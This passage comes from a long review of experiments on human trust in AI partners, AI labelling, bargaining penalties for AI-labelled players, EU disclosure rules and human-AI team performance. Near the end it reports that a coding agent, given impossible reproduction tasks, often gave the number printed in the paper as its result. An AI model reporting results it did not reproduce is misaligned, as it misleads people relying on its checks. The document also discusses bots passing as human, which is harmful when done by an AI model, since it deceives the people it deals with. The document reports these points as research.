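| Points expected from humans | 12.1 | 13.4 (last round) |

If selectors had no preference between AI and human candidates, a gap as large as either of those would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. That is fairly weak evidence from one experiment, but the next experiment found the same reversal.

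Judging from the totals in the table, even late in the game, selectors with one candidate of each kind chose the AI only 57% to 70% of the time, depending on when they kept their points.

Labels made selectors' beliefs more accurate, mainly about the AI. Without labels, selectors underestimated AI candidates by 4.6 points and overestimated humans by 1.7. Labels clearly reduced the underestimation of AI candidates, which was down to 1.8 points by the last round. The overestimation of humans also seemed to shrink, but Jiang and colleagues could not rule out chance.

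The learning model suggests why labels affected the two errors differently. With labels, a disappointing return from a human hardly affected what selectors expected of AI, but a better-than-expected return from an AI still raised their expectations of humans somewhat. This second misattribution disappeared in the longer experiment that followed. Labels also helped selectors learn to take AI candidates' promises at face value while continuing to discount promises from humans.

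Selectors in the labelled groups had more accurate beliefs and also made better choices. Their efficiency loss, the points they lost by not picking the best option, averaged 2.68 a round, almost a third less than the 3.89 lost without labels. Some of that difference may be luck, because humans happened to be more generous in the labelled groups, so selectors lost fewer points by choosing them. By a rough calculation, this would reduce the loss for someone who picks at random by about 0.3 points a round, so it explains only a small part of the difference.

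Selectors who saw labels still earned less than they would have by always choosing the candidate with the longer message, partly because of their slow start.

### Why selectors avoided the AI at first

Selectors avoided the AI at first even though they estimated that choosing a human instead would lose them about 1.6 points, so low expectations don't explain their choice. Based on average returns over the whole game, the loss was about 7 points.

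The early avoidance therefore came from how selectors felt about dealing with a machine, rather than from a mistaken belief. But they also underestimated how much AI candidates would return, so they didn't see how much they lost by avoiding them. Telling people how reliable an AI is may not change the feeling, but it can show them what they lose by acting on it. The selectors' behaviour fits this account, since they chose AI candidates more often as they learned how much those candidates returned.

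Jiang and colleagues describe the early avoidance as an aversion to machines, but it could also be caution. Selectors gave a single number for each candidate and did not say how sure they were. Someone might expect 14 points from an AI but think it could easily return nothing, and expect 12 from a human with much more confidence. A cautious person would then choose the human without disliking machines, and would switch after seeing the AI repeatedly return about 19 points. Selectors also stated their expectations after choosing, so the numbers may not match what they were thinking when they chose.

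### Eighteen rounds, and selectors who stopped investing

The next experiment had another 30 groups and lasted 18 rounds. In the labelled groups, selectors again avoided the AI candidates at first and later chose them more often than the human ones.

Choices also changed in the unlabelled groups, where selectors chose AI candidates 50% of the time and humans 41% in the second half of the game. With enough rounds, some people apparently learned to recognise the better partners from their messages. Labels raised selectors' payoffs by less than in the ten-round experiment, probably because the longer game gave people without labels time to improve. Labels may therefore help most when people have little time to learn.

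Selectors in both conditions chose humans less often as the game went on. Those who saw labels moved their investments to the AI candidates, while those who didn't increasingly kept their 10 points. Selectors were more likely to keep their points after a round in which they badly misjudged the candidates, and those whose beliefs were less accurate overall also kept their points more often.

The errors may have caused the withdrawal, since it would be natural for people to invest less when they keep being wrong about what they will get back. But this isn't proven, because a run of stingy human candidates could both surprise a selector and put them off investing.

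Withdrawing was usually a mistake. If candidates behaved as in the earlier experiments, a selector who picked one at random would get back about 15 points, 5 more than if they had kept the stake. Withdrawing also denied a generous AI candidate an investment because of disappointments that mostly came from humans.

Jiang and colleagues warn that misplaced trust could eventually make established trust collapse. That did not happen in 18 rounds. Judging by their choices, selectors in the unlabelled groups kept their points in only about 9% of rounds in the second half of the game.

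### How human candidates responded

In the ten-round experiment, when labels showed that the AI candidates were better partners, human candidates made little attempt to compete by promising more, returning more or writing more persuasive messages. They returned less as the game went on, which kept their earnings steady even though selectors chose them less often.

A candidate's average earnings per round depend on two things:

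average earnings = chance of being chosen × (30 − points returned)

Suppose selectors choose a human candidate 53% of the time and the candidate returns 15 points each time, earning about 8 points a round. If the chance of being chosen falls to 39%, the candidate can still earn about 8 points a round by returning between 9 and 10. These returns are only illustrative, but they show how a candidate can make up for being chosen less often by keeping more of each investment.

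In the 18-round experiment, human candidates in the labelled groups returned around 10 points, just enough for a selector to break even, and selectors invested in a human about 40% of the time. Returning this little stops working when selectors lose patience, and the human candidates earned significantly less in the second half of the game than in the first.

The comparison groups give reason to doubt that competition from labelled AI made people stingier and then poorer. In the first experiment's all-human groups, selectors also chose candidates less often over time, and candidates also returned less and kept their earnings steady. In the 18-round experiment, human candidates' earnings fell both with and without labels. Jiang and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the lower returns or the lost investments came first.

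Greater generosity might have helped the human candidates as a group. Across the 15 labelled groups in the ten-round experiment, selectors chose humans more often where humans returned more. But selectors couldn't recognise individual candidates from one round to the next. Someone who returned 18 points instead of 12 would give up 6 points every time a selector chose them, while any improvement in the reputation of humans would benefit all five human candidates in the group. Each candidate therefore did better by leaving the generosity to others. By contrast, sellers on a website with customer ratings can win business through their own generosity.

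### An earlier case for hiding the machine

The best-known evidence against labels is a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko, Jean-François Bonnefon, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, reported in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. Bonnefon and Rahwan later worked on the partner selection game. Their interest in labelling came partly from Google Duplex, a voice assistant that could book a restaurant table by phone without the person who answered noticing it was a machine.

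In one experiment, 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a single partner. About half played with a human and half with a bot that ran a learning program called S++. The researchers told only some participants the truth about which kind of partner they had. By comparing people who had the same kind of partner but different information, the researchers could measure the effect of the label separately from the partner's behaviour.

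People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, averaged over true and false labels. The rates differed mainly because cooperation between humans declined during the game, while the bot kept cooperation steady.

People cooperated about 10 percentage points less with a partner they believed to be a bot, which eliminated the bot's advantage. The label had no clear effect in the first round, before either player had done anything, but it had one in the second and third rounds, even after a partner had cooperated. After 50 rounds with a bot that was willing to cooperate, people still treated it worse if they knew it was a bot.

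The researchers also tried to remove the bias without hiding that the partner was a bot. Before the game, they told another 190 people that data showed people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argued that the people who deal with bots should decide whether bots may pass as human. A bot can't ask each person for permission, because asking would reveal that it is a bot, so people would have to agree on a policy in advance. The researchers compare hiding a bot's identity with auditioning orchestra musicians behind a screen, which makes hiring both fairer and more effective. Hiding a machine may make cooperation more effective, but it can conflict with respect for the person it deceives.

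### Why the experiments disagree

Jiang and colleagues suggest that labels look worse in one-shot games, where people have no chance to learn, than in repeated ones. This fits the one-shot games in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, where the machine penalty appeared only when people knew they faced an AI. But the 2019 experiment does not follow this pattern, even though it gave people far more rounds than Jiang and colleagues did.

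Repetition helps only if the label makes it easier to learn something useful. In the 2019 experiment, each person had a single partner and could see everything it did, so they already knew who was responsible for each outcome and had no one else to switch to. The label could hardly improve their choices, though it could make them less willing to cooperate.

The bots also reacted to how people treated them. When S++ earns less than its target payoff, it tries other strategies and gradually lowers the target, and a lower target makes it less likely to work towards mutual cooperation. People defected more against bots they knew were bots, so those bots' targets fell further. People's initial reluctance to cooperate could thus make a bot a worse partner. GPT-4o could not react in this way in the partner selection game, so people's treatment of it could not make it less generous.

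A simple example shows when a label pays for itself. Suppose a selector always has to choose between an AI that returns 19 points and a human who returns 11. Without labels, the selector picks at random and gets 15 points a round on average. With labels, the selector avoids the AI for the first *k* of *n* rounds and then always chooses it. The label is worth having if

11*k* + 19(*n* − *k*) > 15*n*

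which means that *k* must be less than half of *n*. In a game with only one round, the label costs the selector 4 points. Over ten rounds with two spent avoiding the AI, it brings in 24 points more than choosing at random. If both partners returned the same amount, the label would make no difference to the selector's payoff however long the game lasted. And if the AI returned only 5 points, avoiding it would be right from the start.

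The example depends on the selector eventually discovering how good the AI is. The partner selection game showed selectors what the rejected candidate would have returned. Outside the laboratory, someone who always hires the human freelancer never finds out what the AI would have delivered. A label could then keep people away from a good AI for much longer than two rounds.

Conversation may reduce the loss of cooperation that comes from labelling a partner as an AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, some of them against GPT-5.2, which they knew to be an AI. Each person played seven games, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it, and in 84% when they could chat with it once before each game. Chatting before every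 round added less than one percentage point.

Participants who chatted with a human before every round cooperated about 8 points less than those who chatted with the AI, although that gap was no longer clear in the last three games. People may therefore be as willing to cooperate with a machine as with a person if they can talk to it. A single chat was enough, probably in part because GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated first and rarely broke an agreement, so there was little to discuss afterwards.

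Anwar and Georgalos never hid that a partner was an AI, and they had no group that played with a human without talking. Their experiment therefore can't show how much the label would have reduced cooperation without conversation, or whether people would have cooperated even more if they hadn't known their partner was an AI. Selectors in the partner selection game also exchanged messages with the candidates, but they still avoided the AI at first. However, each exchange was limited to one question and one reply, and selectors could often choose a human instead.

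### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. There is an exception when the use of AI is obvious from the circumstances, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*.

The article also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Organisations that use AI must tell people about deepfakes, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits, and AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it.

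These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement. An EU amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July, and its most important change was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment did not change the substance of the disclosure duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

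Jiang and colleagues present their results as evidence for such disclosure rules. The results do support disclosure where people repeatedly choose between humans and AI, the two differ in reliability, and people can see the outcomes. A freelance marketplace with good records might meet these conditions. A customer who asks a company's chatbot about a refund usually can't choose a human instead and may never use the chatbot again. For that customer, the 2019 experiment is probably a better guide to the possible downside of disclosure, and the newer one with GPT-5.2 gives some reason to hope that the downside is now small.

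The experiments are also narrow, since one team found the reversal in 30 labelled groups that all used the same model. Selectors would have learned much less from the icon if some models had been generous and others stingy. In late October 2026, the list of 2026 articles in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Publications* did not include a journal version of the study.

People also have to notice a label for it to work. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which people rated a short text on nutrition. Only about 42% of those whose copy carried an AI label reported that it had mentioned a source. The label barely changed the ratings, perhaps because so many people had missed it. A note on an article is easier to overlook than an icon beside each of two candidates, so a legal notice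 may have weaker effects, both good and bad, than the icons did.

The European Commission says the law's disclosure duties reduce the risk of deception and manipulation, and people can object to being deceived even if the deception earns them a few extra points. Experiments can show what people lose through disclosure and when they gain something in return, but these findings don't settle whether the law is justified.

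The researchers haven't yet tested what happens when only some AI agents are labelled. Suppose a market has five humans who return 11 points each and five AI agents that return 19 each, but two of the AI agents are unlabelled. The average return from unlabelled partners is then about 13.3 points. Someone who assumes all of them are human will learn to expect about 2.3 points too much from people.

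## Who is included in a group deal, and on what terms

In the partner selection game, a selector picks a candidate, who then decides how to split the money. In many real deals, people bargain over who takes part and how much each person gets in the same negotiation. A person can be included in such a deal without being treated well. For example, three founders of a company may all sign the same agreement even though one of them receives a much smaller stake.

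When three players bargain and any two can make a deal without the third, researchers can measure whether a player is included separately from the share that player gets. A two-player game can't separate these, because leaving out either player means there is no deal. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used a three-player game of this kind in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. Players whom the others saw as AI were left out slightly more often, but most of the money they lost was due to getting smaller shares of the deals they joined.

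### Dividing 12 points among three players

In each round, three players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. They made proposals by clicking on a grid in which each cell stood for one possible division, and they could not communicate in any other way. A deal became final once at least two players had held the same cell for ten seconds. The third player could join them and take the share that the cell provided, but a player outside the final deal got nothing.

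Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and steadily lost value until it was worth nothing after two minutes, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly. The same three people played ten rounds together. One randomly picked round determined each person's bonus.

The final sample was 2,234 people in the United States, in 776 groups. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human. Players did not know which label the others saw for them. Because people made all the decisions under the same rules, the labels must have caused any systematic difference in earnings between players labeled "Human" and those labeled "AI".

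### What the AI label cost

The table shows the results for mixed groups, which had players of both labels.

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Share of rounds in which the player was in the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | 99.6p | 87.3p |
| First offer from a player who faced one opponent of each label | about 3.3 points | about 2.5 points |

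AI-labelled players earned about 18% less. To find out how much of that came from exclusion and how much from worse terms, Godazgar and colleagues used the fact that

average earnings = chance of being in the deal × average earnings when in the deal

The chance of inclusion differed by 4.7 percentage points. At average earnings of about 93p per deal, that accounts for 4.4p of the earnings gap. Earnings within deals differed by 12.3p. Because players were in about 86% of deals, that difference accounts for another 10.6p. Exclusion therefore accounts for 29% of the gap and worse terms for 71%.

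This calculation probably understates how much exclusion matters. A player who fears that the other two will settle without them has a reason to accept a poor share, so the threat of exclusion can worsen that player's terms even when nobody is left out.

AI-labelled players also earned less when all three players joined the deal, which happened in 58% of the agreements with complete records. In those deals, being labelled Human rather than AI added about 12p a round to a player's earnings. Players who joined later generally got less, but AI-labelled players were no more likely to join last, and they still received about half a point less after accounting for the order of joining. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance.

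Godazgar and colleagues cite an experiment by Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues that used the same bargaining rules but found a different pattern when players were labeled by gender. Women earned less than men, mainly because other players left them out.

The label mostly changed how the money was divided among players. In groups with two Human-labelled players and one AI-labelled player, the three players' average earnings add up to £2.42 a round, the same as in all-Human groups. But the AI-labelled player got 66p and the others 88p each, compared with about 80p each in the all-Human groups. This gap was nearly twice as large as in groups with two AI-labelled players.

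### First offers and final partners

Players offered AI-labelled opponents less from the first proposal. When Human-labelled players faced one opponent of each label, they typically proposed to keep 6.3 points and give 3.3 to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. AI-labelled players, who did not know their own label, made a similar distinction. The result fits earlier work, mentioned in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, in which people negotiating to form teams offered machines less than they offered humans.

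The gap between offers to Humans and offers to AIs was smaller among older players. People under 30 offered Humans 0.86 points more than AIs, and people aged 50 or over offered Humans 0.47 points more.

When Human-labelled players faced one opponent of each label and made a deal with only one of them, they made it with the Human 63% of the time. AI-labelled players in the same position did so 53% of the time. They may have cared just as much about the label, because a deal also depends on what the other side wants. Two Humans in a group can each prefer the other. But when a group has only one Human, both AI-labelled players may want a deal with that player, who sees two AIs and has no label-based reason to favour either.

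In two-player deals, people kept 5.4 points for themselves with an AI and 5.3 with a Human. This is only weak evidence that people keep more with an AI, which Godazgar and colleagues had expected. The figures cover only accepted deals, so they leave out any players who tried to take more from an AI and ended up without an agreement.

### Why experience did not remove the gap

In the partner selection game, labels helped selectors because the AI candidates returned more, and selectors came to prefer them within ten rounds. In the bargaining game, AI-labelled players did not clearly do better over ten rounds. The best estimate is that the earnings gap shrank by less than half a penny per round, but the data are compatible with anything from the gap narrowing by about 11p to it widening by about 4p over the whole game.

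The overall figure may also combine opposite trends. In the researchers' model, the premium that Human-labelled players gave Human opponents in first offers grew from about 0.6 points in the first round to 1.1 in the last. In groups with an AI majority, however, the earnings gap was smaller in the second half of the game than over the game as a whole.

A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the label did not predict behaviour. People made the decisions behind both labels, so there was no better kind of partner to discover. This is an inference from comparing the two games, which also differ in many other ways, and the bargaining experiment did not test it.

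The inference doesn't explain why people would keep responding to the label if players labelled AI and players labelled Human behave alike, since a careful observer could learn that the label doesn't matter. People may have learned from the game that low offers to an AI work. Suppose two players propose a deal that gives the AI-labelled player 3 points. Accepting is often sensible, because the others can settle without that player. The others then see an AI accept 3 points and offer the same next time. They never find out that a Human-labelled player in the same weak position would also have accepted.

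If that happened, the players' beliefs about what an AI would accept could have sustained the gap even if those beliefs were accurate. Nobody asked the players what they expected, so they may simply have cared less about treating an AI fairly. The two-player games in which people treated machines worse than they treated humans left the same uncertainty.

### When the AI acts for a person

The researchers found no clear evidence that people treat an AI better when told it might represent someone. They told half the groups that some players might be AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The earnings gap was 16.0p in the first case and 14.8p in the second. However, the researchers could not rule out that the delegate description cut the gap by about half, or increased it by nearly as much.

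Other experiments suggest that it does matter whether a person receives a machine's winnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that their 1,198 participants showed much more concern for a machine partner's payoff, and returned its favours more, when they knew that a person would receive the money than when they knew that nobody would. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues likewise found, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, that people were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings benefited a human.

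The effect of giving an AI's earnings to a person may depend on the decision. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people at a Japanese university divided 100 points with a human or with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The two sides took turns making offers, and delay reduced what both could earn. People opened by offering 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI. When the AI's earnings could go to another participant, they still offered it only 38.3. But they accepted 98% of its opening offers of less than half the points, compared with 86% when nobody received its earnings.

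Refusing an offer can destroy another person's earnings, while making a low offer only reduces them. This may explain why people's replies depended more than their offers on who would receive the AI's points, and it would fit the weak effect of the delegate description on how people divided 12 points. The explanation is tentative because Fu and colleagues had only 26 people in each condition and did not tell them outright that the AI's points could go to someone else. Participants had to infer this from a rule about their own pay.

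People may also apply different standards to an AI that makes offers for someone. In two experiments reported in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) paid 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to guess how socially appropriate most others would rate various decisions. In one experiment, some participants judged ways a person might split £10 with a stranger, and others judged the same splits made by a language model after the person had delegated the decision to it.

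Participants rated the model's offers as less appropriate, and they thought it more acceptable to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human. But they did not object more when a machine rejected an offer than when a human did. People represented by an AI may therefore meet less resistance when it rejects bad offers for them than when it makes offers.

Participants in Japan rejected the AI's low offers less often when a person stood to gain, even though rejecting a delegate's offer seems socially acceptable. These don't necessarily conflict, since people can consider a refusal acceptable and still not want to cost someone money.

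People may also treat partners differently for choosing to delegate. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, the gap between how people treated ChatGPT and humans was twice as large when partners could choose whether to delegate as when a random draw decided. Partners who chose to delegate scored 0.63 on an index of how favourably people treated them, while those who chose to decide for themselves scored 0.71. The gap may be larger partly because people rewarded partners who kept the decision, as well as penalising those who gave it away.

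### When nobody can see who gave what

Labelling a group member as an AI does not always lead to unequal treatment. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found no sign of unequal treatment in a public goods game, where group members each decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Each group had three people and a simple computer program, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI.

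In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and could contribute any number of them. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token contributed earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the player who gave it. If everyone contributed everything, each player would finish the round with 150 tokens. A player who kept all 100 while the other three contributed everything would finish with 212.5.

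The 236 participants typically began by contributing 40 to 50 tokens and ended at 30 to 40. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between groups with an AI label and groups without one. A test that the researchers had not planned in advance ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Five tokens is about an eighth of a typical contribution, so the study could have missed a small penalty, but probably not one as large in proportion as the 18% gap in the bargaining game.

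Mutzner and colleagues think the result may be explained by what players saw after each round, which was only the group's total contribution. They could not tell whether the AI, or anyone else, had been generous or selfish. The program contributed everything in some groups, nothing in others, and the previous round's average in the rest, but its strategy made little difference to what people gave.

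The payment rule may matter at least as much as feedback. In the bargaining game, a player can take a point away from the AI and give it to a human. In the public goods game, someone who wants to give the AI less must give everyone less. Holding back one token costs the AI 0.375 tokens and the two other people 0.75 tokens between them. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the one about feedback, because the pot was shared equally and contributions were anonymous in every group.

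Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that a human majority may protect an AI member from worse treatment. They point to a 2025 experiment by Kinga Makovi and others that did find a machine penalty when people believed all their partners were machines. But a human majority doesn't always help. In the bargaining game, the AI-labelled player fared worst when the other two were labelled Human.

### Whether others disapprove of treating a machine badly

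A person who treats one member of a group badly can also lose the trust of the others. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five earlier studies, with 7,917 people in total, that tested whether this loss of trust is smaller when the mistreated member is a machine. In the main experiment, a "helper" received money and chose whether to split it equally with a "beneficiary" who had none. A "punisher" could give up a quarter of their own money to take away half the money of a helper who refused to share.

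A fourth player, the "trustor", learned what the helper or punisher had done and then decided how much money to entrust to that player, under the usual rules of the trust game. Trustors were always human, but a bot could play any of the other roles.

| | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who would punish a helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
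| Share of money entrusted to a helper who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share of money entrusted to a helper who did not share | 14% | 27% |

Trustors admired people who shared with a bot almost as much as people who shared with a human. The main difference was that they were more forgiving of people who shared nothing with a bot than of people who shared nothing with a human. People who were selfish towards a bot therefore lost less trust and risked less punishment. Bots also gained less trust by sharing than humans did.

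Makovi and colleagues attribute part of this to uncertainty about social norms, or shared ideas of what people should do. Trustors who thought more people expected helpers to share also distinguished more sharply between helpers who shared and those who did not. If people are unsure whether others object to mistreating a bot, they have less reason to hold that mistreatment against anyone.

The researchers then tried telling trustors that most people thought helpers should share. In one study, this raised the trust bots gained by sharing with humans from 44 to 55 percentage points, but had no clear effect for people who shared with bots. In the next study, it raised the gain for people who shared with bots from 37 to 46 points, but had no clear effect for bots. Both analyses excluded participants who did not believe the message. Telling people what others think may help, but the effect is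 not dependable.

### What follows for people represented by AI agents

A person who sends an AI to negotiate could lose money simply because it is labeled as an AI. If the 18% penalty carried over, an openly identified AI agent would have to earn about 21% more than the person before the penalty to break even. The person might still prefer to use the agent to save time, and would then have a motive to hide that it is an AI.

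Guaranteeing AI representatives a place in the final deal would close only part of the earnings gap. If AI-labelled players in the bargaining game had been included as often as the others but on the same terms as before, their average earnings would have risen from about 73p to 77p a round, still 11p less than the others earned. An organisation that wants to know whether people with AI representatives do worse would have to check how much they receive as well as whether they are included.

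Some of the people who impose this penalty may later face it themselves. When asked after the game whether they would be willing to delegate future negotiations to an AI, participants gave an average answer of 4.1 on a six-point scale.

The size of the loss outside the laboratory is uncertain. The players labelled as AI in the bargaining game were people, and a real AI might argue better, make different offers or refuse bad deals more consistently. Players could not explain their offers to each other, whereas in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment a single chat greatly increased cooperation with an AI. The largest possible bonus was £3.06, and players had no lasting reputation to protect. The analysis also excluded people who could not correctly recall their opponents' labels, so the effect may be weaker where labels are easy to miss.

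The bargaining experiment also didn't let people choose whether to delegate, and few others do. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that only a small share of the more than 100 human-AI experiments in one review involved structured delegation of decisions. It also cites an experiment in which delegating to agents increased cooperation in a collective-risk dilemma, where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups could still see that benefit despite a penalty for using an AI if the agents' own decisions make the group more cooperative.

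## How misplaced trust affects the performance of the whole group

One person's loss is not always a loss to the group. In the bargaining game, players labelled as AI got worse terms, but most of what they lost went to the other players. In the partner selection game, picking the stingier candidate didn't change the group's total, because the stake tripled whichever candidate received it. The group lost only when selectors kept their 10 points, because giving them to a candidate would have added 20 points to the total.

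Misplaced trust can lower a group's overall performance in several ways. Experiments show that teams often use AI badly and that people carry behaviour from their interactions with bots into their interactions with other people. The worry about many people relying on one AI rests mostly on statistics, and research on how bots change large populations is mostly mathematical modelling. Some of these harms would occur even if everyone trusted AI exactly as much as it deserved.

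### Teams that do worse than their best member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots. The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but trailed whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

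The result depended on who was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One set of experiments shows both patterns, with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
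| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation fits this, assuming that the person and the AI make mistakes independently and that people never abandon an answer the AI shares. By this calculation, when only one of the two was right, people chose the right answer about 60% of the time for reviews and 86% for birds. Always choosing the AI's answer would have been right in 69% of those review cases.

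Someone who knew the AI was better and cared only about accuracy could have scored 73% on the reviews by copying its answers. People who scored lower must have misjudged the AI or themselves, or wanted something besides accuracy, such as making their own decision. Someone who judged both correctly and cared only about accuracy could still fail to beat 73% if they had trouble telling which of the AI's answers were wrong.

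People working with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, still tend to do worse than the better of the two would alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read experiments on this kind of AI. The October 2026 release covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

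Combinations of a person and an AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the task. Dividing work this way may help, but those experiments could also have differed from the rest in other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

Adding a person may also help very little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared answers from more than 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that ranged from expert knowledge to spotting deception. The AI got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. A program that chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was got 69.3%.

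People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers would have given 78% accuracy. The program found few of those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. No person decided whom to trust, so misplaced human trust can't explain this result.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions where its confidence was lowest. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. People improved by 17 points where the AI's suggestions were right but showed no clear improvement where they were wrong, so they had learned the AI's answers but not how to catch its mistakes.

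### Researchers with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to rerun the analysis behind a published social science paper, look for errors in its code or data, and propose further checks of its conclusions.

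Some teams used no AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. Other teams were AI-led, which meant they had to leave the work to ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
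| Teams that proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams. This difference is statistically clear, but the difference in minor errors is not. ChatGPT brought no measurable benefit, although the 2024 meta-analysis suggests that combining people with AI should have worked well here, because people were much better at the task than the AI.

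Overtrust could explain the missed errors, but Brodeur and colleagues did not measure what teams expected of ChatGPT, and the other evidence is mixed. Members of AI-assisted teams later said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, though the recorded times show no clear difference. However, the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors. That could be chance, but it is not what you would expect if heavy reliance were the problem. Teams may instead have missed errors because they spent time on ChatGPT that they would otherwise have spent reading code.

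The poor result of the AI-led teams is out of date. *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, tested agents that write and run code on their own on 54 social science papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of 221 tasks correctly without help, and got every task right for 78% of the papers. The two studies used different papers and rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The newer study also didn't test whether agents could find coding errors, the task on which human teams had their largest lead. But a team that learned in 2024 to expect little of AI might now trust a much better tool too little.

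Alizadeh and colleagues also gave Claude Code some tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. It recognised all of these when it had only the available data and code, but just 63% when it also had the published paper. It tended to report the number printed in the paper instead. An AI that checks other people's work this way can repeat the original mistake while appearing to confirm the result.

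### When many people rely on the same AI

Groups often do better than their individual members because mistakes cancel out. *More Isn't Always Better* notes in its review of earlier research that this works best when opinions are independent. If everyone asks the same AI, they may all make the same mistake.

Suppose *n* people each estimate a number. Their errors average zero and have the same variance *s*², which is the average squared error, and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The error variance of the group's average estimate is then

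*s*²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

This is because the sum of the *n* errors has variance *ns*² from the individual errors plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² from the pairs, and averaging divides this variance by *n*².

For ten people with independent errors, the variance of their average is 0.10*s*². If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.55*s*², slightly higher than for two people with independent errors. At that correlation, adding more people can never bring it below 0.50*s*².

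The formula shows how shared errors make a group less accurate, but advice from a good AI also makes each person more accurate. Suppose ten people start with independent errors, each with a variance of 100, and all consult an AI whose error variance is 25. The outcome depends on how much weight each person gives the AI's advice.

| Weight on the AI's advice | Error variance of each person | Error variance of the group's average |
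|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 51 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

Each person's answer is most accurate with a weight of 0.8 on the AI's answer, so someone with perfectly calibrated trust would choose that weight. But if everyone does so, the group's average is worse than if nobody had used the AI. The group does best with a weight of about 0.3, which would be too low for a person working alone. Shared errors can therefore harm a group without any misplaced trust, and correcting people's undertrust could make the harm worse. The group can avoid this by collecting everyone's own estimate before adding the AI's answer once.

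The example assumes that people's errors are independent to begin with, but many people often get the same difficult cases wrong. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured this in an experiment on cancer diagnosis. Participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time. The researchers combined individual answers into simulated committees, which were right 70.5% of the time. A majority of three people with independent errors would have been right 75.6% of the time.

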